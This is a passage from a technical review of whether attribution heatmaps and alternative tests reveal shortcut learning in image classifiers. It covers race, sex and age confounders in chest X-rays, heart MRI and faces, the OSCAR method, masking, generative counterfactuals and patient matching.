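Training did have some effect, since the gap between light and dark photographs was wider for the confounded networks, especially with the alpha-beta version of LRP. Unlike the other methods, deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened photographs for the confounded networks, and showed no noticeable difference for the other networks. That is roughly what an auditor would want. But the researchers published these results as histograms and didn't calculate how much of the variation training explained, which they had done for the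 watermark.

The experiment gave the methods advantages they would rarely have in practice. An ordinary heatmap merges the channels into one number per pixel. Most networks receive red, green and blue values, so lightness has no separate channel. The researchers also knew which channel to examine. Because they did not analyse where the attribution fell, we can't tell whether the confounded networks' maps would have looked unusual to a person.

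### What people notice after seeing heatmaps

Heatmaps may also affect which explanations people consider. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images and the network's answers for them. Half also saw LRP heatmaps of those images.

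Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted the answers into features a heatmap could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general attributes, such as colour, contrast, blur or background. General attributes made up 45.4% of the features listed by people without heatmaps and 16.1% of those listed by people with heatmaps.

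This doesn't prove that the heatmaps misled anyone. Nobody had established how much the network depended on colour or contrast, so the participants with heatmaps may have been right to mention these attributes less. The general category also included the background, which a heatmap can highlight. Because the figures are shares, naming more legs and ears lowers the share of everything else. Alqaraawi and colleagues say only that heatmaps might divert attention from general attributes.

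The participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, slightly more than the 55.1% for those without. But across all participants, only 46.9% of predictions were correct when the network had detected an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it had failed to detect one that was. People searching for a confounder need to understand such errors. The researchers suggest showing heatmaps together with measures of the whole image, such as brightness or contrast.

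### Is a diffuse map itself a warning?

A diffuse map may still be informative. If a classifier is supposed to detect a small fracture but its attribution is spread evenly over the X-ray, something is probably wrong, even if the map doesn't identify the cause.

A diffuse map is a good reason to investigate when the real evidence is compact and comparable networks that use it produce concentrated maps. Without such a comparison, a diffuse map may only reflect the method, since input gradients often look like static even for good networks. The disease may also be spread out, as when pneumonia affects both lungs. In the marketplace photographs, both the real traces of AI generation and the misleading traces of compression covered the whole frame, so a diffuse map could not have shown which of them the network used.

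A concentrated map can also miss a confounder, because a network can combine a compact cue with a spread one. Suppose Model C's score is half the mean of four pixels that show a lesion plus half the mean of all 100 pixels. If every pixel has a value of 0.5, gradient × input gives each lesion pixel 0.065 and every other pixel 0.0025. After scaling, these become 1 and about 0.04, so the map shows a bright lesion on an almost black background, even though half of the score comes from overall brightness.

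Summing the attributions would help here, because the 96 faint pixels hold 48% of the total. With a real network, the auditor would also need to know how much attribution normally falls outside the lesion, since some of it may be noise or legitimate evidence.

To establish a norm for comparison, Achara and colleagues divided chest X-rays into regions and compared how three networks ranked them: the network under test, a reference network trained on balanced data, and a network trained to recognise the patient's sex. The regions that linked the test network to the sex classifier were scattered across the image, which suggests that the cue is spread out.

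The researchers aren't certain of this. The task was to detect pleural effusion, which has no fixed location, so the regions important to the reference network may also vary between X-rays. A different type of network trained on the same data seemed to use a more localised cue in one corner. The method also needs aligned images and labels for the attribute, so it can only test a confounder that someone already suspects.

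## Can heatmaps reveal reliance on race, sex or age?

Race, sex and age become confounders when a disease is more common in one group of patients in the dataset than in another. A classifier that relies on them tends to make its mistakes on particular groups of people, so auditors have good reason to check for this reliance. But people often can't tell where these attributes appear in a medical image, so the highlights on a heatmap are hard to interpret.

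### Race in X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this, using three collections totalling about 680,000 chest X-rays and patients' own reports of their race. On X-rays from a collection they had not seen in training, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Similar networks could also detect race from CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

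The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body type gave at most 0.65. The networks did just as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease. The researchers then altered the images to locate the cue.

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
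| Brightest areas clipped, to hide bone density | 0.94–0.96 |
| Shrunk, but still at least 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions highlighted by heatmaps covered | At least 0.67 |

Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. The cue was not limited to either coarse or fine detail. Networks trained on only the fine detail still did well when radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Those trained on only the broad areas of light and dark did clearly worse once the images were visibly degraded.

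The researchers also divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image, though some squares contained little information about race. Networks recognised race better from images with the lungs removed than from the lungs alone, and best from the full image.

Heatmaps did not reveal a region that consistently mattered, and Gichoya and colleagues call this part of their work "non-contributory". The AUC fell when they covered the highlighted regions, so the heatmaps may have correctly marked places the network used, though the covering itself may have caused part of the drop. Much of the information about race remained in the images even with those regions covered.

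An auditor would have trouble detecting such a redundant cue. Suppose a classifier for heart disease relies on race and can recognise it equally well from any of the nine squares. Its output is 0.5 when all the squares are hidden and 0.95 as soon as one is visible. Occlusion gives every square an attribution of zero, and SHAP gives every square 0.05, a ninth of the rise. Neither map has a bright spot to investigate. If another method highlighted one square, covering it wouldn't change the output, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier didn't rely on race. A heatmap that highlighted only the lungs wouldn't rule out reliance on race either, because the lungs alone are enough to recognise race.

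These results show that the cue is available, but not whether a disease classifier uses it. The same is true of the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals.

### Fat and artefacts in heart scans

Demographic cues can also be more localised. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) studied MRI scans of the heart from 218 Black and 218 White people, matched by age and sex. A network told the two groups apart with 95.9% accuracy. The researchers inspected the Grad-CAM maps of all the test images. The strongest highlight was on the heart in only 6% of them. In 42% it was on other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, and in 50% it was on image artefacts, such as faint echoes of the skin and fat that can arise during scanning. The remaining 2% had no clear highlight.

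To check this, the researchers trained new networks on altered images. Accuracy fell to 55.4%, close to chance, when they cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was still 91.3% when they blurred the heart and kept the rest. Most of the cue was therefore outside the heart, as the heatmaps had indicated.

The cue itself is less clear. By chance, the White participants had been scanned earlier on average, and small changes in the scanning procedure may have altered the artefacts, so the network may have partly detected the year of the scan instead of race. Lee and colleagues matched the scan years only when they repeated their experiments on a different kind of network, which outlines the heart, and matching made no difference there.

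Body fat is another candidate. When the researchers matched participants by BMI as well as age, the accuracy of the race classifier again fell to 55.4%. This is surprising because the two groups' average BMI differed by only 1.7 points, while individuals typically differed from their own group's average by about 5 points. If BMI follows a bell curve in both groups, guessing race from BMI alone would be right only about 57% of the time. Matching for BMI should therefore not have removed nearly all of the cue, unless the matched sample was too small to train a good network.

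The heart may also contain more information than the cropped images suggest. A network that saw only hand-drawn outlines of the heart's chambers had an accuracy of 74.2%, much better than 55.4%. This may be because the outlines preserved the heart's position in the frame, which cropping removed.

### Average heatmaps of faces

Averaging heatmaps over a group of people seems a natural way to reduce the noise in individual maps. In *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models*, Fu and Damer (2022) tried this with two networks that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Both networks made more errors for some ethnic groups than for others. In one test, the larger network failed to match photographs of the same person 5.7% of the time for White people and 16.0% for Asian people.

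The average heatmaps nevertheless looked almost identical for all four ethnic groups, and for men and women. The researchers therefore measured how much each pixel's value varied within a group:

variation of a pixel = √(average of (value in one image − group average)²)

If a pixel has a value of 0.5 in every heatmap of one group, and 0.2 or 0.8 equally often in another, its average is 0.5 in both groups. But its values differ from that average by 0 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second.

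Maps of this variation differed between groups. Compared with White faces, the largest differences were around the mouth, chin and forehead for Black faces, on the cheeks and forehead for Asian faces, and at the nose and outer corners of the eyes for Indian faces. Between men and women, the largest differences were on the forehead and chin. The patterns were largely the same across both networks and two collections of photographs.

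Fu and Damer note that some of these regions match measured differences between the groups' faces. This makes it more plausible that the maps reflect real differences, but the researchers did not alter the regions to see whether the errors changed, so the match doesn't explain the errors. Both networks learned mostly from photographs of White men, so the errors may come from too little training on other faces rather than from a shortcut.

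### Comparing three networks

Achara and colleagues introduced OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations) in December 2025. It compares heatmaps from three networks and doesn't require a person to recognise the cue. If a disease classifier relies on sex, its heatmaps should resemble those of a network trained to recognise sex. But the two networks can also have similar heatmaps for reasons unrelated to sex, such as both using the centre of the image. OSCAR uses a third, reference network to allow for this.

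1. Take the audited network and train two others: the reference network, which learns the same task from balanced data, and the attribute network, which learns to recognise sex from those same balanced images.
2. Compute a heatmap from each network for every test image. The researchers mostly used Grad-CAM.
3. Divide the images into regions, average the attribution within each region, and rank the regions within each heatmap, with 1 for the most important. The regions can be squares, superpixels or parts of an anatomical atlas.
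4. For each network, take the median rank of every region over all the test images. The resulting list is the network's rank profile.
5. Use linear regression to predict the audited network's profile from the reference network's, and keep the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. Do the same for the attribute network.
6. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

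The result is called a partial correlation:

partial correlation = Σ a × s / √(Σ a² × Σ s²)

Here a is a region's residual for the audited network, s is its residual for the attribute network, and each sum runs over all regions. A value near 1 means the audited network departs from the reference in the same direction as the attribute network. Each region's contribution is a × s, and OSCAR rescales these contributions and displays them as a map.

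Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair, the attribute is gender, and the photographs have five regions.

| Region | Reference rank | Gender rank | Audited rank | Gender residual | Audited residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Forehead | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouth | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2.3 | 4.6 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

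The gender ranks are uncorrelated with the reference ranks, so the regression predicts the average rank of 3 for every region. It predicts 2.4, 2.7, 3, 3.3 and 3.6 for the audited network. The products add up to 7, and the partial correlation is 7 / √(9.1 × 10) = 0.73. The mouth contributes most, because both the audited network and the gender network rank it much higher than the reference predicts.

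The background makes the second-largest contribution, even though all three networks rank it last. Its product is positive because the audited and gender networks both rank it lower than the regression predicts. A region can therefore stand out on a contribution map because two networks both rank it low.

The partial correlation also measures the direction of a departure from the reference but not its size. If an audited network ranks the regions exactly like the reference, except that it swaps the two least important ones, the mouth and the background, the difference is tiny but the partial correlation is −0.92. An auditor therefore can't tell from a value near 1 or −1 how strongly the network relies on the attribute.

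### What the correlations showed

The researchers tested OSCAR on networks with a strong built-in shortcut. The training set from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, had 4,975 images of blond women and 4,975 of men who weren't blond, but only 25 of blond men and 25 of women who weren't blond. The chest X-rays from CheXpert had the same imbalance between sex and pleural effusion. The brain scans from ADNI, an Alzheimer's study, came from 174 healthy women and 140 men with the disease, but only four healthy men and two women with the disease.

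| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Partial correlation, ResNet-50 | Partial correlation, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images. Achara and colleagues tested whether such values could arise by chance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and recalculating the correlation. This test probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because neighbouring regions are not independent. A Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 has only 49 cells, which the software stretches over up to 256 regions. Shuffling breaks up the smooth patterns that two unrelated maps might share.

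In a more convincing test, the researchers weakened the shortcut by raising the share of the rare combinations from 0.5% of the training images to 10, 20, 30 and 40%. Accuracy in the worst group rose, and the partial correlation fell. For CheXpert, a plain correlation between the audited and attribute networks hardly changed, so the comparison with a reference was essential.

In CelebA, the partial correlation went from strongly positive to negative as the data became more balanced. In CheXpert, it only moved towards zero, apart from a small negative value for Inception v3 at 40%. The researchers infer that gender cues in faces are localised, because the network could learn to give particular regions less weight than the reference did. They infer that sex cues in chest X-rays are diffuse, because the resemblance to the sex classifier faded without a consistent opposite pattern.

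The contribution maps fit this interpretation. They were scattered for the chest X-rays, while for CelebA they highlighted the lower face at first and increasingly the hair as the data became more balanced. But the change of sign is weak evidence on its own. A network trained on nearly balanced data should rank regions almost like the reference, and the five-region example shows that small differences can then produce a strongly negative value. An experiment with planted cues, some compact and some spread out, would test the inference better.

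### Encoding without reliance

Results from the same networks confirm what Brown and colleagues found for age, that a network doesn't necessarily rely on an attribute it encodes. The table gives the AUC of a simple classifier that predicts gender or sex from each network's internal features.

| Dataset and network | AUC for the attribute, biased training | AUC for the attribute, balanced training |
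|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA, Inception v3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, Inception v3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| ADNI, ResNet-50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

In four of the five cases the two values are close, although the balanced networks were much more accurate in the worst-performing group. In an extreme example, Lee and colleagues could predict race with about 95% accuracy from the features of networks that outline the heart, even when those networks were trained only on data from White people or only on data from Black people.

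OSCAR's partial correlation separated the biased networks from the more balanced ones, so it captured something that encoding missed. But it is only a correlation between heatmaps, so the researchers also tested whether the highlighted regions affected the predictions. They weakened features in regions linked to the attribute and strengthened those in regions linked to the task. They also tried this with the map's values moved to the wrong places. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

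| Dataset and network | Unchanged | OSCAR's map | Misplaced values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, Inception v3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert, Inception v3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The improvement for ResNet-50 on CelebA was large and depended on the location, which is good evidence that the map found regions that mattered. On chest X-rays, the effect was small or slightly harmful. If the sex cue is spread over the same area as the signs of disease, no choice of regions can remove one and keep the other. Pleural effusion also varies in position, so a single map for the whole dataset may strengthen the wrong places.

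### Groups of images with similar shortcuts

A map for the whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore keep the ranks for each image separate instead of taking medians. They calculate two partial correlations for each image. The first, shortcut alignment, compares the audited network with the attribute network, controlling for the reference, as OSCAR does. The second, task alignment, compares the audited network with the reference, controlling for the attribute network.

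Each partial correlation has its own map of contributions, from which the researchers keep only the positive values. They then look for patterns that recur across images. SpRAy does this by clustering ordinary heatmaps, while this method groups maps that already separate the shortcut from the task. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation:

V ≈ W × H

Each row of V contains the two maps for one image, each row of H is a typical pattern, and W records how strongly each image shows each pattern. The researchers usually chose eight patterns, which they call shortcut groups. An image can belong partly to several groups.

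They tested the method on ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. Besides CelebA and CheXpert, they used photos of birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue samples from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and skin photographs from two sources (ISIC2019). On chest X-rays, the lungs covered 24% of the image. For one vision transformer, 39% of the strongest tenth of the dataset's task map fell on the lungs, compared with only 10% for its shortcut map. The shortcut maps of the individual groups overlapped with the lungs even less. Many highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, where one might expect a cue to sex.

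To find out whether the groups could direct an auditor to the network's errors, the researchers learned the groups from half of the test images and calculated an error rate for each group. They then scored every image in the other half:

risk of an image = sum over groups of (share of the image in the group × error rate of the group)

The table gives the share of errors an auditor would find by inspecting the 20% of images ranked highest in risk, for the vision transformer and ResNet-50, in that order. A random ranking should find 20% of the errors. The last two columns show results for ranking the images by a single alignment score instead of by the groups.

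| Dataset | Shortcut groups | Highest shortcut alignment | Lowest task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 63.5%, 59.3% | 36.5%, 35.0% | 64.8%, 63.5% |
| CheXpert | 57.1%, 40.2% | 27.8%, 25.1% | 60.8%, 43.0% |
| Birds | 48.1%, 73.8% | 29.8%, 36.7% | 46.2%, 79.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 43.4%, 46.2% | 17.1%, 19.7% | 55.3%, 53.6% |
| ISIC2019 | 40.2%, 31.5% | 20.7%, 18.8% | 44.2%, 34.5% |

Inspecting the groups found far more errors than random inspection would, but using low task alignment alone did better in nine of the ten cases. Resemblance to the attribute network was much less useful, and for tissue samples and skin photographs it was no better than chance. Most of the useful information therefore came from differences between the audited network and the reference.

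This may be because each heatmap explains the class its own network predicted. If the audited network predicts "effusion" and the reference predicts "no effusion", their heatmaps explain different answers and will probably differ. The reference has a smaller gap between groups and may well be right when the two networks disagree. An auditor who has both networks could compare their answers directly, so a useful test would be whether the heatmaps reveal errors that this comparison misses.

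### What happened when researchers suppressed the regions

Achara and colleagues also tested whether the shortcut regions caused the unequal performance. In one experiment they covered the eighth of each image with the highest shortcut contributions, while avoiding the strongest task regions. In another they left the image alone and multiplied the network's internal features at each location by

(1 − s) × (1 + t)

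where s and t are the strengths of the shortcut and the task there, from 0 to 1, after removing what the two maps have in common. A location with s = 0.5 and t = 0.2, for example, gets a factor of 0.6. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, using the maps of the shortcut groups.

| Dataset and network | Unchanged | Shortcut regions covered | Internal features adjusted | Reference network |
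|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, vision transformer | 23.7 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 27.6 | 28.8 | 19.9 | 5 |
| CheXpert, vision transformer | 36.9 | 29.6 | 24.1 | 10 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 12 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 41.6 | 42.5 | 31.9 | 6 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 18.8 | 3 |
| Camelyon17, vision transformer | 31.6 | 39.5 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 39.8 | 49.5 | 36.3 | 28 |
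| ISIC2019, vision transformer | 38.2 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 14 |
| ISIC2019, ResNet-50 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 24.0 | 11 |

Covering the shortcut regions widened the gap in seven of the ten cases. In one of the other three, ResNet-50 on CheXpert, covering random regions narrowed the gap by almost the same amount as covering the shortcut regions. Covering the task regions usually did more damage, so the task maps had marked evidence the networks' predictions depended on. The results for the shortcut maps are harder to interpret, because covering part of an image makes it unfamiliar to the network, and the same cue may be available elsewhere in the image.

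Adjusting the internal features narrowed the gap in every case, though by only 0.1 points for ResNet-50 on CheXpert. Suppressing randomly shuffled shortcut regions mostly had little effect or made things worse, so the location mattered. For the tissue samples and skin photographs, suppressing the shortcut without also strengthening the task signal helped little or not at all. The researchers suggest that the source of these images leaves traces, such as stain, colour and resolution, that suppressing regions cannot isolate.

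Repeating the adjustment five times reduced the gap further in some cases. For the vision transformer on CheXpert, the gap fell to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but for ResNet-50 it rose to 47.6. In all ten cases in the table, the reference network had a smaller gap than the adjusted one. An auditor who has trained a good reference network to compute the maps might therefore do better to use that network instead of the audited one.

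### What an auditor has to know already

OSCAR and the shortcut groups both require someone to name the attribute and label the images with it. OSCAR needs no outlines of the shortcut, which Achara and colleagues count as an advantage. However, an auditor with labels for sex can also measure the harm directly by calculating accuracy separately for men and women with and without the disease. The maps add information about where the cue might be.

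A balanced reference may be hard to obtain. Even CelebA had only 1,374 blond men for the reference's training set, compared with 2,500 images in each of the other three groups. Balancing can also mean discarding so many images that the network becomes less accurate. Achara and colleagues suggest using OSCAR to identify which imbalances are harmful, so that developers can keep more of their data. But if the reference also relies on the attribute, the regression removes some of the evidence that the audited network relies on it.

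The images also have to line up, so that a given square covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient. Cropped faces and chest X-rays line up fairly well, but skin photographs and tissue samples often don't. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 paper but have not measured how much misalignment their method tolerates.

Even with perfect alignment, two networks can use the same region for different reasons. One might use the lower chest to detect fluid, and the other to detect the shadow of breast tissue. The reference removes part of this overlap, but the audited network might still use the lower chest more than the reference does because it has learned a better sign of fluid. Both papers therefore treat the resemblance between maps as evidence that a network may rely on an attribute, not as proof.

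The demographic tests cover only sex and gender, and race in chest X-rays could be a harder case. If almost any part of the image is enough to recognise race, a race classifier might use one part and a disease classifier another. Their rank profiles would then differ even if both relied on race, and the partial correlation could be low.

Age could cause the opposite difficulty. In Sharma's example, glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, so the reference network and an age classifier would both rank the disc highly. An audited network would have the same ranks whether it used the disc to recognise old age or glaucoma, and controlling for the reference network would remove the resemblance to the age classifier that the auditor was looking for.

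## Which other tests find what heatmaps miss?

OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute, and the alternatives to heatmaps have requirements too. One test needs only an outline of the lungs. Others need the name of the scanner that took each X-ray, a program that can redraw the image, or permission to retrain the classifier. These tests measure how the classifier behaves, so most of them don't depend on a person recognising the cue.

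### An outline of the relevant anatomy

An auditor with no specific confounder in mind can hide the anatomy that shows the disease and check whether a classifier still detects it. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this for five conditions in *Mask of Truth* (2025), using 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. They made four masked copies of every image. Two hid the lungs and two hid everything else, with one of each pair following the lungs' exact outline and the other using a rectangle around them. The rectangle also includes the heart and conceals the lungs' shape, which could itself be a clue. They trained separate networks on the full images and on each kind of copy, then tested every network on all five versions.

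Networks trained only on X-rays with the rectangle hidden still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.60, so the rest of the image probably contained more than those three facts. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 cases. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when the mask follows the exact outline of the lungs.

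These results show that a cue is available outside the lungs. Results from the networks trained on full images are better evidence that networks rely on it. For all five conditions, those networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. But this comparison isn't entirely fair, because fluid collects around the lungs and an exact outline can cut away part of the disease. Results improved a lot when the researchers showed the whole rectangle around the lungs. Two lungs on a blank background are also unlike anything these networks saw in training. The networks' internal features for full images had an average similarity of 0.90 to those for images without the lungs and 0.76 to those for images of the lungs alone, where 1 means the same pattern.

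The researchers also computed SHAP maps. For the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, the maps highlighted the heart and one patient's pacemaker. A radiologist can recognise a pacemaker and understand why it often accompanies heart disease. When the researchers hid the lungs, the maps highlighted the edges of the image, far from the heart, where nobody could see anything that would explain the highlighting. The masking test had already shown that something outside the lungs was informative, and the heatmap added only a location. Sourget and colleagues warn that SHAP, which explains one image at a time, may also miss cues such as scanner noise.

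Masking cannot catch a confounder inside the region it treats as legitimate. In a second experiment, on 1,345 photographs of the retina, networks had to detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc. Networks that saw only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, while those that saw everything else had 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, which gave little sign of a confounder outside the disc. The researchers then enlarged the masks for only one diagnostic group, so that mask size was linked to the diagnosis. Even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the networks trained on discs to 1.

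This suggests the networks respond to disc size. Doctors checking for glaucoma look at how much of the disc its central hollow takes up, and disc size alone isn't a sign of the disease. A heatmap could highlight the disc whether a network was using its size or the hollow. However, a larger mask also reveals a rim of surrounding tissue, so the experiment doesn't establish that the networks use disc size in ordinary photographs.

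### A program that can redraw the image

Unlike a heatmap, an edited copy of an image can show which property of a region affects the prediction. If darkening an entire X-ray raises the predicted risk from 0.3 to 0.6, overall brightness matters, even though no region stands out. If widening the heart raises the risk, its shape matters. The generative networks in the COVID-19 work changed markers, borders and lungs together, so later methods try to change one property at a time.

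Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, did this without naming a suspect in advance. They trained a generator to redraw medical images in such a way that a particular classifier would keep its original answers, which encourages the generator to represent whatever the classifier uses. The generator had 5,952 internal settings, of which the researchers discarded 2,048 that tended to cause coarse and often unrealistic changes. They turned each of the others up and down in 1,000 images and calculated

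effect of a setting = share of images whose prediction changes by more than 0.15

They kept about ten settings per classifier. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then watched animations of the changes and discussed what they might mean.

One classifier separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Two of its settings enlarged part of the heart or widened the area around the aorta, both known signs of disease. A third darkened the whole image, which raised the predicted chance of an abnormality. The paper's abstract calls this underexposure, but its results describe the darker images as overexposed, which is correct because more exposure darkens an X-ray. The panel suspected that the link came from portable machines, which technicians use at the bedside of sicker patients and whose exposure varies more.

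Another classifier predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye. One setting made the blood vessels in the eye's lining less prominent, a known sign of anaemia, and another added eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also raised the prediction that the patient was female. The blood vessels and eyeliner are so close together that a coarse heatmap could highlight the same area for both.

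The method also produced candidates for the race cue that heatmaps had failed to locate. More visible bones, smaller upper lungs and lower collarbones all raised the predicted chance that a patient was Black. Collarbone height may reflect how technicians took the X-rays. Collarbones appear higher when the beam passes from front to back, as it did in 75.9% of White patients' images and 68.9% of Black patients' images. Bones are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still recognise race when bone density was hidden.

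An expert selected the settings that the panel discussed, partly for how clear and realistic the changes looked, so the published examples favour cues that people can name. Lang and colleagues also found changes in the animations that no expert could describe. The generator took eight days to train on four specialised chips. The researchers expect it to work less well on photographs that vary in background and distance, such as ordinary pictures of skin.

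An auditor can ask an image generator, in words, to add a specific finding to an X-ray. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a generator to add a disease to real X-rays with no recorded disease, then measured how a model's predictions for other diseases changed. A lung mass is not evidence of a hernia, for example, so adding one should not change the hernia prediction. In all four models they tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for others. A foundation model called Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its median predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

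The models therefore seem to treat signs of one illness as evidence for others. This confounder can lie inside the lungs, where masking could not separate it from the disease. Heatmaps were useful once the researchers could compare an original image with an edited one. For one model, the heatmap changed at the added disease rather than where the predicted disease would normally appear.

### When the generator makes mistakes

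An edited image is less informative when the edit changes more than the researchers requested. Two radiologists read 800 of the edited X-rays and judged about 93% realistic. For six of the eight diseases, they found the requested disease in 89–99% of images, and the researchers left the other two out of the later tests. But for most of the diseases other than an enlarged heart, the radiologists also found an enlarged heart in 35–50% of images. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, the figure was 92%, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes oedema. A classifier that reports an enlarged heart in such an image is correct, even though the researchers requested a different disease.

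Cooke and colleagues report median changes, which offers some protection. If 40% of the images with an added hernia also acquired an enlarged heart, a perfect classifier would respond only to those, so its median change would be about zero. At 92%, the median would rise even though the classifier had made no mistake.

Changes that people cannot see are harder to rule out. Both foundation models tended to report oedema whichever disease the generator had added. This could be a shortcut, or redrawing an X-ray could make the lungs slightly hazier. Sending X-rays through the generator without adding a disease would help separate these explanations.

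Retraining offers some independent support for the shortcut. The researchers trained a network on both real and edited X-rays and tested it on real ones. For all six diseases, it had a higher AUC on new images from the same American hospital than a comparable network trained only on real images, with 0.90 instead of 0.77 for oedema. On PadChest, it did better for five of the six. The extra training images might have helped for other reasons, but a flaw in the generator could not have affected the test images, which were unedited. The edited training images also introduced a new bias. Because each had only one added disease, the network tended to underpredict the others when one was present.

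### Records of how each image came about

Hospital records can reveal confounders that a person cannot see in the image. An auditor who has them can choose test images so that the recorded variables no longer predict the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, applied this to 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. For each of the 207 fracture images in the test set, they selected the most similar image without a fracture, using

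dissimilarity = average over variables of (difference / range of the variable)

For a category such as the scanner, the difference is 0 if two images share it and 1 if they don't. Suppose ages in the dataset span 80 years. Two patients who are 8 years apart, have the same sex and were X-rayed on different scanners then have a dissimilarity of (0.1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.37.

| Test images without a fracture | AUC |
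|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for body-mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also matched for scanner, department, urgency and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

An auditor who matched only age and sex would have cleared this classifier, but it did no better than chance after full matching. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and a network could identify the scanner from the X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. A cue from the scanner might not stand out in a heatmap.

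The design of the classifier probably encouraged the shortcut. The researchers shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, which may erase a thin fracture line, and reduced each one to ten numbers that captured the main differences between images. The largest of these differences was mostly due to the scanner. Only 572 training images showed a fracture.

Matching can also provide evidence that a classifier does not rely on the matched confounders. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian fracture detector that first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept more detail. Its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

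A fall in AUC doesn't identify which of the matched variables the classifier used, and part of the fall may come from losing legitimate information. For example, older people have weaker bones, and matching for age removes the benefit of recognising them. Matching also can't balance a variable that nobody recorded.

### One attribute and permission to retrain

With a single attribute in mind, an auditor can change how strongly the network encodes it and see what follows. Brown and colleagues call this shortcut testing, or ShorT. To test for reliance on age, they add a second output that predicts the patient's age and multiply its training signal by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it encode age less. They trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 factors, and measured how accurately a further model could predict age from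 each network's features. They also measured how much each network's performance varied with age:

separation = (|a| + |b|) / 2

Here a is the slope of a logistic regression that predicts a positive answer from age among patients with the disease, and b is the slope among patients without it. A separation of 0.01 means that performance changes by about 10% per decade of age.

If a shortcut causes the unequal performance, networks that encode the attribute more strongly should be less fair. The table gives the rank correlation between encoding strength and unfairness, signed so that a positive value means the two rise together.

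| Task and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Pleural effusion, age | Stronger association | 0.67 | Below 0.001 |
| Pleural effusion, age | Balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | Below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 | 0.07 |

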